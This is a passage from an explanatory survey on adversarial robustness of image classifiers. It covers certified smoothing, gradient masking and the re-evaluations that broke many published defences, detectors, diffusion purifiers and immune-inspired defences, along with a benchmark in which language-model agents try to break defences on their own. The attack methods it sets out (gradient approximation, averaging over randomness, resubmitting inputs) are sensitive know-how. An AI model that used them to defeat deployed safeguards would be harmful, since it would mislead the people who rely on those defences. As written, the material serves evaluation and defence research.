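Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from Gilmer and colleagues' limit for the spheres. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16.

The guarantee works because an attack only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose votes fastest. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ, and its vote share falls from p to

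Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the vote, and a change of length 1 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16, the share could fall to 50%, which is no longer a majority.

The vote share alone can't justify a larger radius, because the limit is exact for a classifier with a flat boundary. For the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 with σ = 1, noisy copies of the point (3, 1) fall in class A 94.5% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.945) is 1.6, which is the true ℓ2 distance from the point to the boundary.

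Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz method. For any original classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share can change by at most 1/σ per unit of movement in the input. The noise limits the rate of change, as length-preserving layers do in LipNeXt.

The guarantee is much weaker in ℓ∞. An attacker who can change each of d values by t can make a change of ℓ2 length t√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R covers an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a radius of 1.16 covers about 5.3/255. A 224×224 image has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only about 0.8/255, a fifth of the usual ImageNet budget. Cohen and colleagues note that a larger picture of the same object stays recognisable under stronger noise. A defender can therefore recover some of the loss by raising σ with the resolution.

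A classifier trained on clean photographs does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. Newer systems often put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the diffusion model estimates the noise incorrectly and produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise the classifier handled worst and trained the classifier on it, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

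### The cost of counting votes

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it by counting votes. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, p is at least about 98.9% with 99.9% confidence. Using this lower limit in the formula reduces the radius from 1.163 to about 1.145. With 100 copies, of which 99 agree, the lower limit on p falls to about 91% and the radius to about 0.67.

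The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the system can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, and ten times as many copies would raise this only to about 4.3σ. A defender can use more noise to get a larger radius, but the classifier then makes more mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image and an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which uses more than one noise level, needs only 10,000 copies per image. But on ImageNet, each copy goes through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 305 million.

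A confidence of 99.9% leaves a chance of up to 0.1% that an unlucky draw of noise makes the stated radius too large. Among 10,000 certificates, up to ten on average could be wrong for this reason. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the confidence level, so a defender can demand more confidence and lose little certified accuracy.

Answering without a certificate takes less computation. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds to classify an image from 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12% of images because the vote among the copies was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can bring the vote close to even with a change just within the certified radius. This rarely produces a wrong answer but can often make the system abstain.

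Some researchers try to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the network as linear near the input and uses that approximation to calculate the effect of the noise, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. A guarantee for the linear approximation holds for the real network only if the method also bounds the approximation's error. Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER, that an estimate of a bound is not a bound, applies to any method that leaves this error unbounded.

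### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, apply smoothing to a group of five networks instead of one. Each network trains on noisy images and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for all the classes, not just the correct label. In the full version, the noise strength differs between networks so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the others. The group combines its members' probabilities using either an average weighted towards networks with higher certified accuracy or a geometric median, which a few badly wrong members have little effect on. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any classifier, so it covers the group as a whole.

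On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with all methods certified at the same noise level, a single smoothed network reached 37% certified accuracy, an older ensemble method 46%, and the best version of CEAR 51%. That version uses the geometric median and does not vary the noise between networks. Varying the noise helped mainly at larger radii. CEAR takes about five times as long to run as a single smoothed network. Sadig and colleagues did not compare CEAR with smoothing methods that use diffusion models.

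The table compares CEAR with LipNeXt and the original smoothing results. All radii are ℓ2 distances, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Clean accuracy is for the certified system, after smoothing where the method uses it.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 0.14 | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 0.28 | 68.6% |
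| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 92.7% | 0.42 | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEAR (2026) | 79% | 0.25 | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEAR (2026) | 79% | 0.5 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | CEAR (2026), more noise | 70% | 1.0 | 25% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 57.0% | 0.14 | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 1.0 | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019) | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing (2019), more noise | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |

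On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies more images at a distance of 0.28 than CEAR does at 0.25, and it needs only a single pass, with no risk of error from random sampling. But this version of LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and was trained on generated images as well as real ones. Without generated images, the best LipNeXt result at 0.28 is 59.2%. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

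On ImageNet, smoothing does much better at the larger radius. Even the 2019 system certifies 37% of images at a radius of 1, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Diffusion models have since improved smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that smoothing with diffusion models still beats its own method on ImageNet, which runs 9 to 12 times faster.

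These figures can't be compared directly with the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% under AutoAttack, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. But a change within that budget has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a certificate at 1.75 covers it. CEAR's full version, at its highest noise level, certifies 10% of CIFAR-10 images at 1.75. That 10% is therefore proved safe against the same ℓ∞ budget at which a different system's measured accuracy is 73.71%.

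The conversion exaggerates the gap. A certificate at 1.75 must also cover many changes that the ℓ∞ attacker can't make, such as turning a single black pixel white, so CEAR's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be well above 10%.

### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers every change within the chosen distance and none beyond it. Turning a photograph by a few degrees or putting a sticker on a road sign doesn't change the meaning, but can alter the pixels by far more than any radius in the table.

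A certificate also shows only that the model's answer is stable. If the model labels a dog as a cat, a large certified radius means it will also label every image within that radius as a cat. Testers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the correct labels, but a deployed system receives new images without them.

In deployment, the system calculates the certificate for the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the certificate's radius is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the original image lies within the certified region, so the model would have given it the same answer. If the attacker has exceeded the budget, the system may certify the wrong answer.

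Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic, but the programs that apply them round their calculations and can contain mistakes. Some programs estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives too low a constant and therefore too large a radius, as with CLEVER. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference program for a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

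Rounding also affects the verification competition. In earlier years, the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the allowed set of inputs. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the result no longer counts against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary can still change class depending on the software that runs the network.

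## Why have so many published defences failed?

Most published defences come without a proof that they work. Instead, their designers attack their own system and report how many images it still classifies correctly. Other researchers have since used stronger attacks to reduce many of these figures, often to almost zero. In many cases, the defence had only made the decision boundary harder for one kind of attack to find, without moving it away from the images.

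### Gradient masking

An attack such as PGD uses the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, so the attack fails even when a misclassified image is very close.

Suppose an image is a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1, and a classifier gives it the score x − 0.45. The classifier answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The boundary is at 0.45, so an image at 0.53 has a margin of 0.08.

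The defender now rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before computing the score. Every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5, which scores 0.05, and values just below 0.45 become 0.4, which scores −0.05. The answer still changes at 0.45, so the boundary hasn't moved. But the score changes only in jumps, and its slope between them is zero. PGD starts at 0.53, where the slope is zero, so it doesn't move. With a budget of 0.1, a tester would count the image as robust, although its margin is only 0.08. Goodfellow used a similar staircase to defeat the CLEVER score.

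The attacker can get around this with an approximate slope. The rounded value is always close to the original one, so she calculates the slope as if the rounding weren't there, which gives 1. She keeps the rounding when she checks the model's answer. Steps of 0.03 then take the image from 0.53 to 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44. At 0.44 the rounded value drops to 0.4 and the answer changes to B. The total change is 0.09, which is within the budget.

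Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. When calculating the gradient (the "backward pass"), the attacker can replace the troublesome step with any smooth function that resembles it, but she should keep the real step everywhere else. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation throughout, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

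A black-box attacker doesn't need the local slope. She can compare the rounded scores at 0.43 and 0.63, which are −0.05 and 0.15. The average slope over that distance is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so she finds the right direction by comparing points farther apart.

Randomness can also mask the gradient. If a defence randomly alters each image before classifying it, a single gradient is valid only for that alteration. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. Gradients can also shrink to almost nothing, or grow out of control, when a defence passes its output through a network repeatedly. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables, so that they no longer had to compute gradients back through the loop.

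### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. They trained one network, then trained a second to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, but not afterwards, they divided the networks' scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities.

Dropping the division by the temperature effectively multiplies every score by the temperature. This kind of rescaling doesn't move the decision boundary, but it shrinks the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost to zero. Croce and Hein later designed their alternative loss to withstand such rescaling.

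This is why earlier attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against distillation. Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided the problem by using the differences between raw scores, and they succeeded on every image. An even simpler remedy is to divide the scores by a large constant again before attacking.

### Nine defences in 2018

By 2018 many researchers were testing their defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and several reported high robustness. Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and attacked the nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each one under the threat model its designers had set.

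Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of those seven completely and one partially. The table gives results for three of the seven, including two versions of one of them.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
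| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding resembles the rounding example. It replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code jumps only when the brightness passes a level. Its designers built an attack for these codes, but the attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp when calculating the gradient, and accuracy fell to zero.

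Combining the defence with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy in the same study. The designers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so its training did not include the images a stronger attack would produce.

The random resizing and padding defence enlarges each image by a random amount and surrounds it with a random border. Its designers considered an attack that accounted for many more of these random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and reduced the model's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten of ten trials.

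Another of the seven, stochastic activation pruning, switches off parts of the network at random. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took one gradient step using one random draw. An iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero. The remaining three defences cleaned images before classifying them or tried to detect attacks.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

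Athalye and colleagues urged designers to test with adaptive attacks, which an attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, knowing exactly how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then bypassed all thirteen defences they had chosen from leading conferences to represent different ideas. Almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, although the case notes describe three papers without such analysis. The table shows seven of the thirteen defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01, or about 2.5/255.

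| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

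k-Winners-Take-All masks the gradient on purpose. In each layer, the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient is valid only in a minute region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to smooth out the jumps. The result of 0.16% is far below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone gives a network of the same design.

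The k-Winners-Take-All paper had also tested black-box attacks, but only with adversarial examples crafted on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best attacks of this kind typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

A defence based on error-correcting codes masked the gradient by accident. It combines several networks, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question about the image. The program passed their outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that largely cancelled out in theory but gave unstable gradients on a computer. Removing the redundant steps and attacking the raw scores reduced accuracy to below 20%. Restarting the attack several times and targeting each wrong class in turn reduced it to below 5%.

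Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes. It probably didn't mask the gradient, but its designers tested it with PGD and two very similar attacks, each limited to ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, with 250 steps to 10%, and with three restarts to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that, like the Boundary Attack, starts from a misclassified image and works towards the original. After a few repetitions of this attack, accuracy fell to 0%.

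Mixup inference blends each input with random other images and averages the results. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that ran PGD many times and averaged the altered images, but if every run fails, the average is unlikely to succeed. Tramèr and colleagues instead accounted for the blending when computing the gradient at each step. Their attack reduced accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% that the underlying network achieved without the defence.

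Asymmetrical adversarial training, the hardest case to criticise, trains a separate detector for each class to resist attacks. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. The weakness was in the attack its designers tested it with, which aimed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. An attack can do that by raising every detector's score equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. An attack that raises one wrong class's score relative to the others doesn't waste its allowed perturbation this way.

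The successful attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. In all but one case, the designers accepted the results. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

A defence that fails re-evaluation may still contain a useful idea. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs them before classification, and it lost most of its reported robustness under attack. But when Tramèr and colleagues directly attacked a network trained on these reconstructed images without adversarial training, the network kept about 10% accuracy, whereas ordinary networks keep none.

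### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The same pattern recurred in 2024 with "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. It gives the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's internal layers into one answer. An attacker would seemingly have to fool many layers at many resolutions at once.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reduced its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

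The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug that produced changes ten times larger than the budget allowed, which made the defence look weaker than it was. The corrected version also includes results from a separate team that had been testing the defence at the same time. Changes that exceed the budget are much easier to catch than a weak attack, because anyone with the altered images can measure how far they differ from the originals, while no comparable check can show that an attack has missed changes that would fool the model.

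### Warning signs

A tester can still look for results that would be impossible, or at least very unlikely, if the attack were working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. With thermometer encoding, images made to fool a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.
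- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so every attack should eventually succeed.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack misses. Fawzi and colleagues' comparison of noise with deliberate attacks implies that random changes should do far worse.
- A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success. Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one, along with many more.

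The rounding example shows several of these signs. PGD stays at 0.53 no matter how large the budget is, while random guesses soon fall below 0.45.

A defence based on error-correcting codes showed one of these signs, but its designers misread it. They took the fall in accuracy at large budgets as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy was still almost 40% at a budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same medium grey. The model then gives every image the same answer, which is right for at most one class in ten, so a properly working attack would have reduced accuracy far below 40%.

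This sign of gradient masking still appears in recent work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on systems that read votes, reports a small network that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. The cross-entropy loss caused the masking, so the researchers changed the loss in their attack.

A tester has to find out why an attack works before drawing conclusions from it. When Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes to images of handwritten digits against a defence built from generative models, its accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The drop came from the defence's erratic behaviour, not from the changes. It misclassified even an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image until the defence failed.

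A defence can also fail without showing any of the signs. Asymmetrical adversarial training seemed to pass the usual checks before Tramèr and colleagues found a better attack. Checking the code for step-like components can also miss gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a model with a smooth front end, whose gradient can be calculated everywhere.

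### Can machines do the testing?

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and far more people publish defences than re-evaluate them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposed several quick ways to measure how much a defence masks gradients, without designing an attack for that defence. Later projects have tried to automate more of the evaluation.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break defences by themselves. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct defences with public code and got the defences from 46 papers running, which gave them 51 real implementations. They added 24 teaching versions from a Google self-study course, which present published defences in simple, readable code.

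The language model works as an agent that can write, run and revise programs. It has to get the defence running, make its gradient usable, try a single FGSM step, and then build an iterative attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy.

| Agent | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
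| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

(The 13% is slightly uncertain. The text of the paper counts six of the 51 real defences, and a figure caption counts nine.)

Most of the agents' failures had more to do with software than with attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a suitable form and obtained a gradient for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its iterative attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When a gradient existed but wasn't useful for an attack, the agent never found a way to fix it.

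Ensemble Everything Everywhere is one of the 51 defences. Only one of the agents produced a valid attack on it, which reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%. Zhang and colleagues, working by hand, had already reduced the accuracy of their copy to 11%.

A perfect score is probably out of reach, because some of the 51 defences are robust. The version of TRADES in the benchmark has a clean accuracy of 85.4%, so an attack would have to push its accuracy below 42.7% to break it. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a TRADES network still had 54% accuracy under AutoAttack. An agent that matched the best human attackers would therefore fail to break this defence and others like it.

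These results describe models from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer agents can do. The tested agents struggled mostly with programming, and models were already improving quickly at it. Carlini and colleagues note that scores on a standard test of software repair had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. But better programming might not be enough, since the agents also failed to diagnose masked gradients.

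*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source program with more than 50 attacks. The program checks a model for gradient masking before it starts the slow attacks. Its main test is whether the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1, which it counts as a sign of masking.

This signal can't detect the masking in the rounding example, where the gradient is zero and never exceeds the threshold. Talluri acknowledges that the signal is less informative for components without a usable gradient. Auto-ART also compares white-box with black-box attacks and measures how much the gradient changes under noise. It flags a model if two of the three signals agree. Comparing attacks could catch a rounding defence, but a gradient that is zero everywhere doesn't change under noise either, so only one signal would respond.

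Talluri reports that the combined check detects 92% of masked models, or 11 of 12 known cases. Talluri set the threshold for the gradient signal using the same 12 cases, so the figure doesn't show how well the check would work on new defences. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, the gradient signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. A steep loss could simply mean that a model is fragile, and the paper gives no separate evidence that either model was masked. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gap between average and worst-case robustness, with 23.5 points in the abstract and 11.2 in the body.

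Auto-ART may be useful for deciding which models to examine first. A model that passes still needs an attack designed for it.

### The defences that held

Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below the claimed level for two of the nine papers from 2018, both of which used adversarial training. Their attacks left Mądry and colleagues' network with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what its designers had reported. The other paper had tested its network with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual maximum perturbation, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept more than 70% at that level.

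Adversarial training has an advantage here because it depends on the attack working. If the gradient is misleading during training, the attack produces weak examples, and the network trained on them will fail against a better attack. The designer therefore has a reason to keep the gradient informative. Mądry and colleagues also ran all the checks on Athalye and colleagues' list before publishing. Later attacks, including AutoAttack, have lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by only a few percentage points.

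Adding another defence to adversarial training has often made networks less robust. Thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and ME-Net were all less robust than adversarial training alone when their designers combined them with it. In each case the extra component probably weakened the attack used during training.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, although the method scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. Its robustness needs checking even within the stated perturbation budget. Talluri, Li, Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some combinations of β, batch size and learning rate, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

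## Can a system fight off an attack as it arrives, as an immune system does?

Adversarial training is finished before anyone uses the classifier. A run-time defence does extra computation on each input as it arrives, so it is closer to an immune response. It may reject inputs that look altered, clean inputs before classifying them, or adjust itself to each one.

An attacker can plan for the rejecting, cleaning and adjusting that a run-time defence does. The defence therefore resists white-box attacks only to the extent that it moves the boundary of the whole system away from ordinary inputs. This boundary is the set of inputs at which the system's final answer changes, after all those steps.

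### Detecting attacks

A detector checks each input for signs of tampering, and the system gives no answer if the detector finds any. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors. Some were extra networks trained to tell attacked images from clean ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's internal features, or checked whether blurring the image or randomly switching off parts of the network changed the answer.

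Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors with an attack that was not designed to evade them. Even against this attack, six did much worse than people had believed. One had seemed to work on handwritten digits largely because the attacks had changed pixels at the edge of the images, which are almost always black in unaltered digits.

They then designed attacks against the detectors themselves. When the detector is a network, the attacker can merge it with the classifier into one larger network that has an extra class, "altered". If Z is the classifier's highest score and D is the detector's output, which is positive when it raises the alarm, the extra class gets the score

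(1 + D) · Z.

With Z = 4 and D = 0.5, the extra class scores 6, the highest score. With D = −0.5, it scores 2, so the network keeps the classifier's answer. To fool both the classifier and the detector, an attacker only has to make a wrong ordinary class score highest in the merged network, and existing white-box attacks already solve this kind of problem. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two worked only on simple images.

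Tramèr (2022) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a system accepts a clean image and either correctly classifies or rejects every image within 8/255 of it. One could use this system to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4/255 and never refuses to answer. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of it for one that the original system accepts, then returns the class the system assigns to that image. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within range. Any accepted image it finds is at most 8/255 from the clean image, so its assigned class must be correct.

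This search is far too slow to run, but it is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr found that most of the detection results he examined would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. More likely, the detectors had been tested against weak attacks.

### Cleaning the input

A purifier tries to remove the attack and pass a clean image to an ordinary classifier. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, the image generators that some smoothing systems also use to remove noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced one called DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It starts by adding noise to the incoming image:

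x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.

Here x is the image, with values between −1 and 1, z is random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α sets how much of the image remains. With α = 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. On this scale, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by up to 0.063, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and ideally the attacker's change disappears with it. The attack can survive if there is too little noise, but too much destroys the picture, and the model may then fill in a different object.

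DiffPure reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences. No adversarially trained network had done as well at the time. But DiffPure is unusually hard to attack properly, because the tester has to take the gradient back through every denoising step, and each step is a pass through a large network. Storing all the intermediate results takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues used a method that reconstructs them approximately.

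In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) calculated the gradient directly by replacing the long chain of steps with a shorter one. They averaged the gradient over many random draws and used it in an ordinary PGD attack, which reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 51%. Their own purifier, which adds and removes noise in several rounds of increasing strength, had 70.47% accuracy under AutoAttack but only about 56% under this PGD attack.

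So AutoAttack, the stronger test for ordinary networks, is the weaker one for these defences. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) still use the older figures in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, where they compare their own defence with DiffPure at 71.29% and Lee and Kim's purifier at 70.47%.

*DiffHammer* (2024) identified two further problems with such tests. One is that they average gradients over the many different cleaned images a purifier can produce from the same attacked image. The changes that would fool the classifier on some of these cleaned images may conflict with the changes needed for others, in which case the gradients partly cancel. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the cleaned images for which a single change to the input can fool the classifier.

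The other problem is that testers usually submit each attacked image only once. A real attacker can often resubmit it until the random noise happens to let it through. If an altered image fools the system 30% of the time, a single trial will probably count it as a failed attack, but the chance that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same weakness in a defence that sometimes misclassified even unaltered digits.

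LoRID, which researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed in 2024, is designed to remove more of the attack while damaging the picture less. It adds and removes a little noise in several short rounds instead of one long round. It also uses a tensor decomposition, which rewrites the image data as a combination of a few simple patterns and discards what doesn't fit, ideally including most of the attack. A white-box attacker can run the same rounds and the same decomposition, but every extra round makes the gradient slower to compute and harder to average. This problem made DiffPure's first results unreliable, so a high score for LoRID is reliable only if it holds up under the kind of test that Lee and Kim and *DiffHammer* used, as well as under AutoAttack.

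### Adapting to each input

Some defences run a small optimisation for every input, changing either the input or the network before producing an output. For example, the "anti-adversary" of Alfarra and colleagues moves each input in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in its first prediction, then classifies the changed input.

Moving an input further into its predicted class may not help, as the linear classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows. The point (2, 0) has a score of 1 and belongs to class A. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 moves it to (1.8, −0.2), where the score is −0.4 and the classifier answers B. The defence then moves both coordinates by 0.5 in the direction that favours B, to (1.3, −0.7), where the score is −3.9. The system still gives the wrong answer, with more confidence. A point that starts in A likewise moves deeper into A, so the defence leaves the system's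 decision boundary unchanged. In a neural network the boundary is curved and the optimisation may change some answers, but there is no guarantee that the changes are improvements.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences of this general kind in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. None was significantly more robust than a fixed network, and some were less robust than the network they were meant to protect. All nine also required extra computation for every input. Croce and colleagues still considered the approach promising, because a system that responds to each input has options that a fixed network lacks.

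### RAILS, an artificial immune response

RAILS, from the University of Michigan, follows the biology much more closely. When a pathogen infects a mammal, immune cells called B cells compete to bind to it. The cells that bind best multiply and mutate, and some of their descendants bind better still. RAILS treats the incoming image as the pathogen and labelled training images as the B cells. It defines "affinity", the strength of binding, as minus the ℓ2 distance between the features that a network computes for the two images, so closer images have higher affinity. Hero and Rajapakse divide the process into four steps.

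The sensing step checks whether an input looks suspicious by comparing the network's class probabilities with the classes of the nearest training images. The two tend to agree when the input is clean. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that caught 95% of successful attacks also flagged 56% of clean images. If ten of 10,000 images were attacks, the system would flag about 5,600 clean images along with the attacks. A false alarm only adds processing time, because a flagged image goes on to the remaining steps. The main experiments skip sensing and send every image through those steps.

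The flocking step in RAILS finds the training images closest to the input, taking the same number from each class. An ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier takes the closest images of any class, so if an attack has altered a cat image to lie among dog images, most of the neighbours it finds will be dogs.

In affinity maturation, the program makes slightly altered copies of these neighbours until each class has a population of 100. It then breeds them for ten generations. It picks pairs of parents from the same class, favouring those closest to the input, mixes their values at random, and adds small random changes to about 15% of the values. Each offspring inherits its parents' class. On CIFAR-10 the mixing uses the output of the network's first layer instead of the pixels. Hero and Rajapakse expect descendants of the true class to end up closest to the input, because a small attack leaves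 an image near others of its kind. (Their printed formula for mixing gives the more distant parent the larger share. With parents at distances of 1 and 3, the closer one supplies each value with a probability of only 1/4. This may be a slip in the formula and not in the program.)
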